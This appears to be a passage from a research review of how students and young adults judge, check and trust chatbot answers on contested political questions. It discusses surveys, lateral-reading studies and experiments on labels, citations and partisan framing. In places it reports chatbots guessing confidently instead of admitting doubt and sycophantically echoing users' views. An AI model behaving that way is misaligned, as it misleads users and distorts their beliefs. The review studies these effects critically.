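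Luxton and colleagues describe what looks like the opposite pattern in Scotland, where 48% of 16- to 24-year-olds thought AI was biased, compared with 40% of all respondents. The article concludes that scepticism is "sharpest among the heaviest users", but these figures compare age groups, not individuals. Only 16% of 16- to 24-year-olds used AI often or very often for election information. Even if all of them thought it was biased, they would make up only a third of the 48%, so most of the young sceptics were not frequent users. Frequent users could still be the most trusting people in their age group.

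Students can also believe that a chatbot is biased while trusting it on facts. A student might think it leans left and still accept its turnout figures for Austria, and could be right about both.

The caucusai poll asked whether AI tools or the candidates themselves gave more accurate information about political candidates. Among voters under 35, 31% said the AI answers were at least as accurate. Rating AI as accurate as the candidates doesn't indicate much trust in it, since 36% of all voters said neither source was accurate.

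The surveys agree more closely about voting decisions. Yousefi and colleagues found that people generally trusted most kinds of political information from AI, but not its help in deciding how to vote. In Verasight's survey, 63% of US adults were not comfortable using a chatbot to help them choose a candidate. Most adults seem more willing to accept facts from a chatbot than judgements, which is roughly what Howell would recommend. They may be less careful when an answer about an issue contains a value judgement and nothing signals that a decision is being made.

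### Feeling free to speak is not trust

In October 2026 the Knight Foundation, an American foundation that funds journalism, published *Young People and the Future of Free Expression*, based on research it carried out with the polling company Ipsos. The report found that high school students and young adults feel least free to speak in places such as classrooms and workplaces, and most free at home and, increasingly, with AI chatbots.

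*Young people trust AI more than the people in their lives* (Werdmuller, 2026), a post about the survey, reports that 48% of high-school-aged respondents who used chatbots felt more free to speak to them than to the people in their lives. The headline describes this as trust, and the summary beneath it applies the 48% to all "young people who use AI". The post explains the finding well, saying that young people fear being judged and don't expect a chatbot to judge them. That explanation has nothing to do with whether they think chatbots are accurate.

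Suppose a student, Maya, thinks immigration should be lower, and most of her classmates disagree. She might try out her arguments on a chatbot because it won't laugh at her or repeat them to her classmates, but still doubt every statistic it gives her. She might also believe all the migration figures her politics teacher gives but never tell the teacher what she thinks. She would then rank the chatbot above the teacher in a survey about where she feels free to speak, but below the teacher in one about whose facts she accepts.

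The 48% may still matter for contested political questions. If these are the subjects students are least willing to raise in class, students may take them to chatbots more than Pew's 19% for news would suggest. A student who talks about immigration only with a chatbot also doesn't hear from classmates who might have challenged its answer. To test this, researchers would have to survey students about where they take the political questions they don't raise at school.

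### What people say and what they do

Google has reported that 77% of UK teenagers say they often or always consider whether online content can be trusted. Considering this can take very little effort. A student could wonder for a second whether an answer is right, decide that it looks fine and paste it into an essay. Teenagers who have had lessons on misinformation also know which survey answer makes them look sensible. The question is about online content in general, so it doesn't show that they treat a chatbot's answer with the same care as a stranger's post.

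Young people's accounts of themselves in surveys can differ from what young people in general do. In CIRCLE's 2026 survey, 73% of respondents said they had voted in the 2024 election, but CIRCLE estimates that youth turnout was 47%. Some of the gap arises because politically engaged people are more likely to take such surveys, and some may come from respondents who said they had voted when they hadn't. Reports of checking an answer are probably less reliable than reports of voting, because voting is a single, memorable act, while checking can mean anything from glancing at a link to reading for half an hour.

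Between 61% and 91% of the same respondents, depending on the issue, said they were very or somewhat informed. When We All Vote and CIRCLE suggest that a wish to look good may have influenced their answers.

Even answers about a specific action can be hard to interpret. Across 27 countries and territories, the Reuters Institute found that 4% of respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines. But only 9% of these respondents used chatbots for news, so the 4% is nearly half of those who could have clicked. The Reuters Institute also warns that people may misremember what they do or give the answer they think is expected. Of those who used chatbots for news, 33% said they had asked one to assess how reliable a news source was. A student who did this could truthfully tell Google that they had considered whether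 the source could be trusted, even though they had left the judgement to the chatbot.

Asking students about other people avoids some of the embarrassment of reporting their own behavior. In a Pew survey, 59% of teenagers said students at their school used chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often. But teenagers may only be guessing about their classmates. Parents' reports have the same weakness. In Pew's survey, 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots, but only 51% of parents said their teenager did, and 28% of parents weren't sure.

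Another problem with trust ratings is that people don't always act on them, as Landes and colleagues found with moral advice. A survey could measure behaviour more directly by asking about one recent occasion, for example whether the student opened any links in the last political answer they received. With the student's permission, researchers could then check what the student says against their browser history, or they could watch the student work instead of asking.

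## How students check sources and chatbot answers when observed

Years before ChatGPT appeared, researchers observed students judging websites and found that the students rarely looked into who had made a page. Studies of how people check chatbots are newer and much smaller, and most use science questions or coursework instead of politics. They suggest that people check answers selectively, and least when an answer fits what they already believe.

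### Tests of online reasoning

Many of the website tests measure civic online reasoning, which is the ability to search for, evaluate and verify social and political information online. Its three main questions are: who is behind the information, what is the evidence, and what do other sources say? A Stanford University research group, which later became the Digital Inquiry Group, drew these questions from the habits of professional fact-checkers.

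Researchers showed 3,446 high school students from across the United States a post with a video that supposedly revealed voter fraud in the 2016 Democratic primary, and asked whether it was strong evidence. The footage came from Russia. The BBC and the fact-checking site Snopes had both written about fake election claims of this kind in 2016, so a short search could have helped. Breakstone reports in *Digital Literacy in an Age of AI* that three students, fewer than one in a thousand, identified the Russian source.

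That figure shows that almost no students traced the video, even though the question was about politics and they were told to judge the evidence. It doesn't show how many believed the video. A student could sensibly reject it without learning where the clips came from, because a few clips prove little about a national election.

*Students Evaluating and Corroborating Digital News* (2021) describes a test of 2,216 Swedish upper secondary students aged 16 to 19. They had to tell adverts from news in screenshots of two newspapers' websites, judge a manipulated photograph of a girl smoking, and investigate a website that denied climate change. Students did best on the photograph, which 66% judged correctly, followed by the climate website, at 49%. On the two newspaper tasks, 25% and 11% answered correctly, but these figures make the students' performance look worse than it was, because a single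 wrong choice made the whole answer wrong.

Only 3% of students got both newspaper pages right. Since 25% got one right and 11% got the other right, about 2.75% would get both right by chance if the two results were unrelated. So students who got one page right were hardly more likely than anyone else to get the second right. The Swedish researchers acknowledge that four items are too few to measure these skills well, and this result illustrates why.

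The climate result is more worrying because about half the students answered incorrectly even though the instructions told them to visit the site and check its information online. Students browsing at home get no such instruction. The odds of answering correctly were about 1.5 times as high for students on the natural science programme as for social science students, probably because the natural science students knew more about the climate. Political knowledge may similarly help students judge political claims, but the test didn't include any.

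Students who cared more about getting credible news also did better on at least one task of every type, while those who believed a larger share of the internet was reliable did worse at judging the photograph and the climate site. Students who rated their own skills highly did somewhat better at spotting adverts on one newspaper's page and at judging the photograph. They did no better on the climate site, so confidence was a poor guide to whether a student could investigate an unfamiliar website.

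### Lateral reading, step by step

Fact-checkers use lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what other sources say about it or its claims. Wineburg and McGrew identified this method by comparing fact-checkers with historians and students. In one task, participants judged an article on minimumwage.com that used Denmark as a warning about raising the minimum wage. The site belongs to the Employment Policies Institute, and Rick Berman, a public relations executive, is behind the institute. But the article looks like neutral analysis because it discusses a New York Times report and the site has a "Research" tab.

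| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to reach the institute | 51 seconds | 220 seconds | 318 seconds |
| Share who got as far as Berman | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Average time to reach Berman, among those who did | 205 seconds | 361 seconds | 419 seconds |

Historians read documents for a living, and four in ten of them never found Berman. Careful reading was evidently not enough. Breakstone describes the slower participants as reading down the page closely and clicking more or less at random. The fact-checkers instead did roughly the following:

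1. They glanced at the page just long enough to find the name of the site or its publisher.
2. They opened a new tab and searched for that name.
3. They looked down the list of results before choosing one, a habit called click restraint.
4. They read what outside sources said about who runs the site, and followed up any new name. Here the institute's name leads to Berman, and Berman's name leads to a profile of him on the American television programme *60 Minutes*.
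5. They compared what the page claimed with what independent sources said.
6. Only then did they decide whether the original page deserved a close reading.

Students who don't do this have to rely on what they can see. In *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words*, Wineburg and Ziv (2025) say that the look of a video or the authoritative tone of a website's "About" page often sways both students and adults. According to research cited in the Swedish study, students also tend to confuse a high position in Google's results with quality.

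On contested political questions, lateral reading can raise doubts about an article without refuting it. The article's Big Mac prices, $5.60 in Denmark and $4.80 in the United States, may both be right. But learning about Berman gives the student reason to suspect that someone chose this comparison to make a case, and so to look up Danish wages as well as Danish burger prices. The student still has to decide how to weigh higher pay against more expensive food.

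### What carries over to a chatbot

The company behind a chatbot's information, such as OpenAI or Google, is the same for every sentence. Knowing that OpenAI made ChatGPT doesn't help a student decide whether its figure for Austrian turnout is more reliable than its prediction for Britain. There is also no author whose career or funding the student could look up.

Students can still ask the other two questions, but answering them takes more effort. If the chatbot's answer contains links, a student can investigate each linked site as a fact-checker would, though one answer may require five or six such checks. If it has no links, the student can pick out the factual claims and search for them one at a time. A student can't verify a value judgement by looking it up, but can search for people who reject it and read their reasons.

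Wineburg and Ziv argue that people have long confused how well information is presented with how good it is, and that chatbots make this worse because they present everything well. Wineburg and Ziv cite a paper by OpenAI researchers on why chatbots state false things. In training, a chatbot that says "I don't know" gets the same score as one that gives a wrong answer. Because a guess is sometimes right, guessing scores better on average, so chatbots answer confidently where a careful person would admit doubt.

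Wineburg and Ziv have little evidence of their own so far. In a pilot study, they asked students to evaluate a ChatGPT answer that cited no sources. One student said "It touches on everything you could think of to ask", and another wrote that it "gave a detailed response". Wineburg and Ziv don't say how many students took part. They suspect that the chatbot's confident tone swayed students, but these two praised its coverage and detail. The quotes are better evidence that students judged the answer by its surface than that its tone swayed them. Separating the effect of tone from that of coverage and detail would take an experiment that varies one while holding the other fixed.

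Answers without sources are less common than they were, because many chatbots now search the web and link to what they find. These links make checking easier for some people.

### Checking the summary instead of the sources

The closest look at how people use those links comes from an Israeli study, *When the source is a bot* (Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari, 2026). In the summer of 2023, the researchers watched 30 adults aged 18 to 39, 20 of them undergraduates, use both Google and Bing-Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that cited its sources. Participants first advised an imaginary friend on whether to buy an expensive detox kit, then chose a second topic, such as disposable utensils or Ritalin for children. They gave a recommendation before searching and again after using each tool.

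On Google, all 30 students opened at least three sources, and 23 went to official ones such as the Ministry of Health. Only one searched for information about an author, so even with a familiar tool, few read laterally in the full sense. On Bing-Chat, half clicked the links it provided, mainly to see whether it had summarised its sources faithfully. This check does not show whether reliable sources agree, because the chatbot chose the sources.

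Suppose a chatbot tells a student that lowering the voting age creates lasting voting habits, and links to a briefing by the Electoral Reform Society. The student opens the link, finds the claim there and is satisfied. The chatbot summarized the briefing accurately, but the society campaigns for votes at 16, and its briefing leaves out the caveats in the Scottish research. A fact-checker would have searched for the society's name and then for other studies.

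Checking a summary against its source is still worthwhile because it catches claims that the linked page doesn't support, but many participants didn't do it. Twelve said they judged the chatbot by the kinds of site it linked to, and one undergraduate complained that it had offered news sites when he wanted scientific sources. They knew some of those sites by name but didn't look into them. A dozen participants trusted the chatbot because they thought machines were more objective or more knowledgeable than people. One said it had never occurred to him to open the sources.

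None of the students asked the chatbot why it had picked its sources or how expert they were, although the researchers had shown them all how to ask such questions beforehand. Asking might not have helped much, because a chatbot that picks poor sources may also overstate their quality, and students would have to check that claim too.

*Where Information Comes From*, from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), found something similar with newer chatbots. The center interviewed adults in the United States and India who used a chatbot at least weekly and followed the news at least somewhat closely. Many took the presence of links as proof that an answer was accurate. They might open the list of sources or hover over a link to see the site's name, but few clicked through every time. One American saw no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to". Several Indian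 interviewees thought of chatbots as neutral collectors of information. One used Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, to avoid "one-sided opinions" from officials and news channels.

When CNTI's interviewees did check an answer, they seemed most often to ask a second chatbot. This can expose an error if the two disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence because chatbots are trained on much of the same text and may retrieve the same pages, so they can share a mistake. On a question like the voting age, both chatbots' answers could also reflect the same values, and a student might mistake that for a consensus.

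### What such small studies can establish

Samples of this size can show that a habit exists and how people explain it, but not how common it is. Half of the participants in the Israeli study clicked the links. Even if they had been a random sample of young adults, the true share could have been anywhere from about a third to two thirds, and the researchers instead chose them to get a mix of educational backgrounds. The finding that no one asked the chatbot about its sources is more informative. If one person in ten habitually did this, a group of 30 would include at least one such person about 96% of the time. The habit was therefore probably rare among people like these in 2023, when most of them had little experience with chatbots.

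CNTI used the think-aloud method, in which people share their screens and say what they are thinking while they work. This can reveal that someone who ignored a link took its presence as a guarantee, whereas a browsing log might show only that they ignored it. However, people tend to be more careful when someone is watching, as Dabran-Zivan and colleagues say of their own study. Failures to check are therefore better evidence of people's usual behavior than successes are, because someone who ignores the links in front of a researcher probably ignores them at home too, while someone who opens them may only be trying to do well.

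Dabran-Zivan and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew study that found a similar pattern in the everyday browsing of 900 American adults who shared their data. When an AI summary appeared above the search results, they were less likely to click on a result and more likely to stop browsing altogether.

### Missing what an answer leaves out

This research covers school pupils less often than adults. In *The Illusion of Understanding*, Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025) studied 63 French pupils aged 14 and 15. Each pupil worked through six science problems with ChatGPT 3.5, asking as many questions as they liked and rating every answer. The researchers then sorted the answers into good explanations and weak ones, which were vague, isolated or circular.

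Pupils rated 75.9% of the good answers and 71.4% of the weak ones favourably. Scored in the same way as discernment, the difference is about 0.05 out of a possible 1. It may be this small partly because the researchers counted the middle rating on their three-point scale, "general/incomplete information", as favourable. A pupil who correctly gave a vague answer that rating was therefore counted as having rated it favourably.

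The 63 pupils asked only 22 follow-up questions across 378 attempts at a problem, and 49 pupils never asked one. When they judged a suggested question to be poor, they still used it about three-quarters of the time, so noticing a weakness often didn't lead them to act on it. However, the researchers had written some of those poor questions on the worksheet, and pupils may reasonably have assumed they were meant to use them.

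Pupils who felt more positive about AI, or who said they already knew the topic, were worse at telling good answers from weak ones. Abdelghani and colleagues measured knowledge by asking pupils how confident they were, so the result for knowledge may reflect overconfidence instead. Real knowledge can help a lot. CNTI watched two interviewees who already followed the subject check the dates of sources. One noticed that all the articles behind an answer dated from early 2024, and the other noticed that the links on a fast-moving story were a month old.

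Vague answers are a particular risk on contested political questions. For example, "Experts disagree about the effects of lowering the voting age" is true and sounds balanced, but it leaves out which effects, which experts and how strong their evidence is. Because it contradicts nothing students believe, it gives them little reason to ask for more.

### What sets off a check

According to CNTI, its interviewees verified an answer when it contradicted what they assumed or when a mistake would have serious consequences. People who asked about their legal rights, for example, confirmed the answer with a government site or a law firm. Many said they checked other answers only if they felt something was off.

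Interviews with American students identified more reasons for checking or not checking an answer. For *College Students’ Credibility Assessments of GenAI-Generated Information for Academic Tasks*, Choi, Bak and colleagues interviewed 25 students at three universities between April and June 2023. About half were undergraduates, two-thirds studied information science, and most used ChatGPT 3.5. Students were more likely to check an answer if the task mattered, if they could test the answer, if a professor had warned them about chatbots, or if they didn't trust the chatbot much. They were less likely to check if a deadline was close. One student said he would "probably not" evaluate the answer if he was in a hurry.

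These reasons suggest that students will treat the same political question differently in different settings. A student who asks about the voting age for a graded essay could lose marks over an invented statistic, but a wrong answer would hardly affect the same student asking out of curiosity on the bus. People rarely notice any consequences from their own mistaken opinions about immigration or taxes, so fear of a harmful mistake may seldom prompt anyone to check a political answer outside school.

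Choi and colleagues found that students checked code by running it and names by searching for them, but saw less point in evaluating something like a poem. A political answer's judgment about which consideration should win is more like the poem, because no search can settle it. If students treat it the same way, they would check the turnout figures but accept the judgment unchecked. This is a guess, since the study didn't ask about politics, but one interviewee came close to the problem. This student distrusted Google because it returned people's opinions, and preferred ChatGPT for "serious questions" because its answers seemed unbiased.

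Several of these students asked the question again in different words and compared the answers, a check that would work quite well on politics. If a student asks why 16-year-olds should vote, then why they shouldn't, and gets a confident verdict for each side, they have learned that the verdict depended on the wording. Rewording is a poor way to catch a factual error that the chatbot makes consistently.

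In *What Does It Mean to Use AI Critically?*, Lee and Yu (2026) examined what students look for when they are required to evaluate a chatbot's suggestions. The 44 participants, 32 master's students and 12 undergraduates training to teach, attended two universities in the southern United States and used a purpose-built chatbot for a course project. After making a suggestion, the chatbot asked them to either accept or adapt it and to write down why. Their reasons fell under eight criteria: accuracy, completeness, relevance to the assignment, fit with the audience, practicality, creativity, fairness and ethics.

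That list is richer than those in most of the other studies, perhaps because the software required students to give a reason. It shows what students can do when prompted, which may differ from what they would do alone. Most of the criteria concern whether a suggestion is useful, so a student writing a persuasive essay for lowering the voting age to 16 could judge a one-sided answer relevant, complete and well suited to the audience without considering whether it was fair.

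Lee and Yu also warn against judging students by whether they change the chatbot's text. Students who adapted suggestions scored 1.61 on a measure of how critically they evaluated information, and those who accepted them scored 1.44, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a group this small. Some students accepted a suggestion for good reasons, and others changed one only to fit their audience. A teacher who sees that a student has rewritten a chatbot's paragraph on immigration therefore can't conclude that the student questioned it.

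### Answers the student already agrees with

If contradiction usually prompts a check, students may not check answers they agree with. Choi and colleagues found that students openly judged an answer on a familiar topic credible if it matched what they already believed, often after a quick read. One of CNTI's Indian interviewees likewise checked whether ChatGPT's answers on gold prices "match [their] thinking".

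It is partly sensible for students to be more suspicious of claims that contradict what they already believe. When someone knows a subject well, a surprising claim is more likely to be wrong than a familiar one. A student who knows that Austria lets 16-year-olds vote is right to check an answer that denies it. The habit works less well when the prior belief is a political opinion, because the student may hold it for reasons unrelated to the fact in question. For example, supporting votes at 16 on principle doesn't help a student judge whether turnout statistics are accurate.

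People who check a claim don't always check it fairly. In the Israeli study, 16 of the 30 participants searched for or favoured information that confirmed their views, and the same people did so on both Google and Bing-Chat. One man thought people should use only reusable utensils. When he found arguments for disposable bamboo ones, he asked the chatbot, "What are the disadvantages of bamboo utensils?" A medical secretary who opposed Ritalin for children read on an official health site that American experts recommended it for some four-year-olds. She dismissed the page, asked the chatbot about side effects and kept her opinion. Both looked further after finding something they disliked, but their questions were unlikely to produce anything except support for their existing views.

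*Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (Zhu, Hartland and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to contested politics. In the week before the 2024 European Parliament election, the researchers had 331 German citizens with a median age of 30 use a voting-advice chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The chatbot answered questions about parties and policies, asked for the user's position on policy statements and explained how parties compared. The researchers then interviewed ten of the users, aged 21 to 53.

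The interviewees knew that chatbots make mistakes, and one said he would "never blindly rely on it" for elections. Yet few questioned what this chatbot told them, and none could recall a specific falsehood or instance of bias. They trusted it because it was professional and coherent, and because the parties it recommended matched the results of their earlier preparation for voting. One interviewee, a 45-year-old who had never used such a chatbot and disliked AI, accepted its recommendations until someone mentioned that they might be inaccurate. This person noticed only then that the chatbot had echoed their opinions and never disagreed.

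One interviewee's second thoughts are weak evidence, but the survey of all 331 users is consistent with them. Users placed themselves on an 11-point political scale, and each step to the right was associated with 32% higher odds of reporting more bias in the chatbot. Someone at 8 therefore had about four times the odds of someone at 3. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier tests that found language models lean left. Right-leaning users may have noticed a real slant that others missed because they agreed with it, or they may have been more suspicious from the start. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. Its users also leaned left overall and were mostly past school age, though students with firm political views could plausibly react similarly.

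Uneven checking can distort a student's beliefs even if the chatbot's errors favour neither side. Suppose Hannah supports letting 16-year-olds vote, and a chatbot gives her 100 wrong claims about it, 50 that help her side and 50 that hurt it. She checks 10% of the claims she likes and 60% of those she dislikes, catches the error every time she checks, and believes the rest. She ends up with 45 false beliefs that favour her side and 20 that go against it. If the chatbot is sycophantic and 80 of the 100 wrong claims help her side, those numbers become 72 and 8.

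## Experiments on what makes a chatbot answer seem trustworthy

People who don't check an answer have to judge it by the name on it, the links beside it, and whether it sounds right. Interviews can't show how much each of these matters, because real answers differ in all of them at once. In an experiment, researchers can change one and keep the others the same. Nearly everyone in the experiments below was an adult recruited online, and only one sample is known to have included many students.

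### The name on the answer

In *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task* (Fabio, Rantuccio and Bruno, 2026), 103 people with a mean age of 25, half of them university students, judged whether the answers to 30 problems were correct. The researchers had prepared all the answers but labelled half of them "ChatGPT" and half "Computer". Participants accepted 68.0% of the answers labelled "ChatGPT" and 63.4% of those labelled "Computer".

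Ten of the problems were easy sums. The other 20 were trick problems such as this one: a bat and a ball cost €1.10 together, and the bat costs €1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The right answer is 5 cents, although 10 cents is tempting.

| Answer shown | Accepted from "ChatGPT" | Accepted from "Computer" |
|---|---|---|
| Trick problem, correct answer | 51.1% | 47.4% |
| Trick problem, tempting wrong answer | 54.2% | 50.3% |
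| Easy sum, correct answer | 98.6% | 92.4% |

Only the difference on easy sums is clearly more than chance. Fabio and colleagues report it as six times the odds of acceptance, but when acceptance is close to 100%, a difference of a few percentage points changes the odds greatly. On the trick problems, discernment was about −0.03 under both labels, meaning participants accepted wrong answers slightly more often than correct ones. The ChatGPT label made participants a little more likely to accept answers, but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Participants mostly couldn't solve the trick problems themselves, and people who could might have reacted differently.

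A much larger experiment found the opposite. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) used answers that Google's AI had written to nine questions, five of them policy debates, such as whether more gun control would lead to less crime. Some of the 4,927 US adults in the experiment saw the text presented as an AI answer, and others saw the same text presented as an ordinary search result. Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy it was, and on average they trusted the AI version less. This result is fragile because it was the only one whose significance changed when Li and Aral reran their analysis with another statistical test, and because trust fell clearly on only one topic, government policy to fight inflation.

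The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they compared AI with different things. ChatGPT may well sound cleverer than "Computer" but less dependable than Google. Li and Aral's comparison is more useful for a student choosing between a chatbot and a search engine. However, they collected their data in 2024, and frequent users of AI trusted the AI answers more, so any loss of trust caused by the AI label may have shrunk as use has grown.

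People also credit AI with abilities they have seen no evidence of. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), Naito and Shirado offered participants a box containing $1 and a second box containing either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only the second. They learned that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that the second box held $3 only if it had predicted they would take that box alone. Because the contents were already fixed, taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only the second. In one of the studies, with 601 people, 42% to 45% gave up the guaranteed dollar when they believed an AI had made the prediction, compared with 15% when a random device had filled the box.

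Participants estimated the AI's accuracy at about 62%, even though there was no real prediction and they had no information about its record. The task was very different from judging an answer to a political question, but the result suggests that some people will assume an AI has a track record when they aren't shown one. A related study found a somewhat larger effect for human experts, so the effect isn't unique to AI.

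### Links and other marks of quality

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 adults ask GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. Some participants got relevant citations, and others got links picked at random from the answers to other participants' questions. Each citation appeared as a small number that showed a web address when participants hovered over it.

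Ding and colleagues found that relevant citations raised trust in an answer by about 0.39 points, and that five citations raised it no more than one did. Answers with random citations scored 0.27 points lower than those with relevant ones, only about 0.13 points above answers with no citations. The researchers conclude that even random citations increase trust, but a difference that small could easily be chance when individual ratings vary by more than two points.

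The penalty for random citations is also odd. Participants hovered over the citations of only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, and for the other 90%, a random citation looked exactly like a relevant one. People who had uncovered a random citation did not trust later answers less. Few participants can have noticed the problem, so much of the 0.27 may also be chance. The analysis treated every rating as independent, although each person gave about ten. This makes differences between groups look more certain than they are, and it affects the 0.39 as well.

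When people looked at a citation, they tended to rate the answer lower. Perhaps the address disappointed them, or perhaps they looked because they already had doubts. Answers with random citations that people had hovered over averaged 7.55, against 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An irrelevant citation therefore doesn't seem to raise an answer's rating once somebody looks at it. Ding and colleagues recorded only hovering, so their results don't show what happens when people read the linked page.

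Li and Aral's experiment is a stronger test. References raised trust in the AI's answers, and did so just as much when the researchers had replaced one with a broken, irrelevant or invented link. For two of the nine questions, they replaced nothing because Google's own references were already faulty. One bad link among several is easy to miss, so the result mainly reflects how seldom people check the links. The effect was larger among people without a college degree. School pupils don't have degrees either, but a 45-year-old who left education at 18 may have little else in common with a 17-year-old.

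Citations seem to raise trust less on the most divisive political questions. In Li and Aral's experiment, citations raised trust in answers about civilian oversight of the police and about inflation policy, but had no clear effect on trust in answers about gun control, immigration, taxes or healthcare. In another study, 66 Americans who called themselves liberal or conservative saw six screenshots of chatbot answers, on topics including abortion, gun laws and immigration. Half of the answers had three citations and half had none, and the citations made no significant difference to trust. The sample was small enough to miss a modest effect, and participants could not click on links in the screenshots, but the result is consistent with Li and Aral's. Readers who reject a claim about immigration, for example, may also reject the source cited for it.

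Li and Aral tested two other cues. In some answers, green highlighting marked statements that a search had supported, and orange marked those with conflicting evidence or none. Highlighting lowered trust on average, even when some of it was green. Other answers ended with the percentage of users who had supposedly found the information helpful. The percentages were random, but low ones reduced trust on seven of the nine topics, including gun control, where real references had no clear effect.

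### Agreement with what the reader already thinks

Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers to their political questions slightly more than answers to their other questions, a difference of 0.31 points out of 10. They suggest that people word political questions to suit their own views and then receive answers they like. For example, a student who supports voting at 16 might ask only why 16-year-olds deserve the vote, and get an answer they agree with.

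This explanation is plausible but untested. It came from reading the questions and answers, and nobody measured whether an answer matched the asker's views. People also trusted answers to factual questions more, by 0.37 points. Since a question can be both political and factual, some of the political advantage may come from people asking for facts. The estimate is also imprecise, and the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.6 points.

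The screenshot experiment tested the effect of political agreement directly by controlling which side each answer took. The researchers instructed a ChatGPT model to reply as a Democrat, an independent or a Republican, and participants rated the chatbot's competence and morality on seven-point scales. When the answer came from the other side, participants rated the chatbot about 4.6 for competence and 4.3 for morality. Those ratings were 0.55 and 0.97 points higher, respectively, when the answer came from the participant's own side, and 0.56 and 0.85 points higher when the answer was moderate.

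Readers rated answers that opposed their views as less trustworthy, but rated answers from their own side as hardly more trustworthy than balanced ones. This is encouraging for developers who want chatbots to present several positions, since students of any political view may accept such answers. But a balanced answer can also earn undeserved trust, for example if it presents both sides of the immigration debate evenly but gets the migration figures wrong.

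Disagreement lowered the chatbot's moral rating more than its competence rating. This seems to fit McGrath's point that people tend to see good moral judgement in those who already agree with them, even though the adviser here was a program playing a role.

### A chatbot that seems to take sides

A chatbot that argues for lower taxes usually also sounds like a conservative, so it is hard to know whether a liberal user objects to the argument or to the chatbot's apparent politics. Kim, Seckin and colleagues separated the chatbot's position from its party in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026). They had 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue of their choice with a GPT-4.1 chatbot that spoke as a member of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. Participants then rated their satisfaction with the discussion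 on a five-point scale. The table compares the other kinds of chatbot with the one that agreed with participants and spoke as a member of their own party.

| Chatbot's party | Agreed with the user | Disagreed with the user |
|---|---|---|
| User's own party | Baseline | −0.80 |
| Other party | −0.28 | −0.71 |

Disagreement reduced people's satisfaction with the chatbot more than its party did, and when the chatbot disagreed with them, its party made little difference. Satisfaction is different from trust, but it probably affects which chatbot people go back to.

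The experiment mainly tested whether chatbots that defied partisan expectations could reduce hostility between the parties. Participants rated their warmth towards each party from 0 to 100, and Kim and colleagues measured how much higher they rated their own. Compared with talking to a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them, this gap was 3.1 points smaller after talking to one from their own party that disagreed, and 5.3 points smaller after talking to one from the other party that agreed. Participants most enjoyed talking to the agreeable chatbot from their own party, though it did the least to improve their feelings about the other party. Their positions on the issue didn't change, and most of the effects had disappeared a month later.

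*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, July 2026) examines whether people accept a verdict from a chatbot whose politics differ from their own. It reports two experiments with 705 US adults, whose average age was about 45. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, asked a chatbot about each one, and rated it again. One chatbot used left-leaning news sites and had instructions to reflect a left-wing outlook. The other was its right-wing counterpart. Participants used both chatbots in the first experiment and chose one in the second.

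| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, experiment 1 | Change in trust, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

When the chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust fell by about as much as it rose after a correct verdict. People resisted somewhat more when the chatbot called a false headline true. The right-leaning chatbot misjudged or failed to verify 14% to 20% of the true headlines, and the left-leaning one 9% to 12%. Both had instructions to consult fact-checking sites where possible, so an ordinary chatbot might do worse.

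The chatbot's apparent politics mattered much less than its verdict. In the first experiment, a correct "true" verdict raised trust less if both the chatbot and the headline seemed politically distant from the participant. He and colleagues found no such pattern for false headlines. In the second experiment, 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one, so too few people used an opposing chatbot to test the pattern again. These choices suggest that people care about a chatbot's politics when choosing one, even if they mostly believe whichever one they use.

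An explicit accusation of bias has a stronger effect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as one about rent control. Some first read a message saying that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party, shown beside a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with one of that party's politicians. The message reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%, and those who read it wrote more and argued back more.

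General trust in AI chatbots was only 0.10 standard deviations lower among people who read the message, which would put their average at about the 46th percentile of those who didn't. A survey that measured only trust could easily have missed that the message made people much harder to persuade.

The results of these two studies may differ because of what participants knew about the chatbot and what they had to give up to agree with it. In the study by He and colleagues, participants saw a list of news outlets and had to infer the chatbot's politics. DiGiuseppe and Robison told participants that the chatbot was biased against their party, just before it challenged one of their beliefs. A student who has heard a politician call a chatbot "woke" is closer to the second situation, especially if the student supports that politician.

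### Answers that give reasons

An explanation can expose a wrong answer if the reasoning is bad, but it can also make people more likely to accept that answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants saw correct and incorrect chatbot answers with and without explanations. Explanations made them more likely to accept both kinds of answer, more confident, and less likely to ask a follow-up question. When the chatbot gave a wrong answer with an explanation but no sources, participants got only 17.2% of the questions right. The study used questions with right answers. Explanations might have more influence on questions of values, because there is no fact to look up, or less, because people already know what they think.

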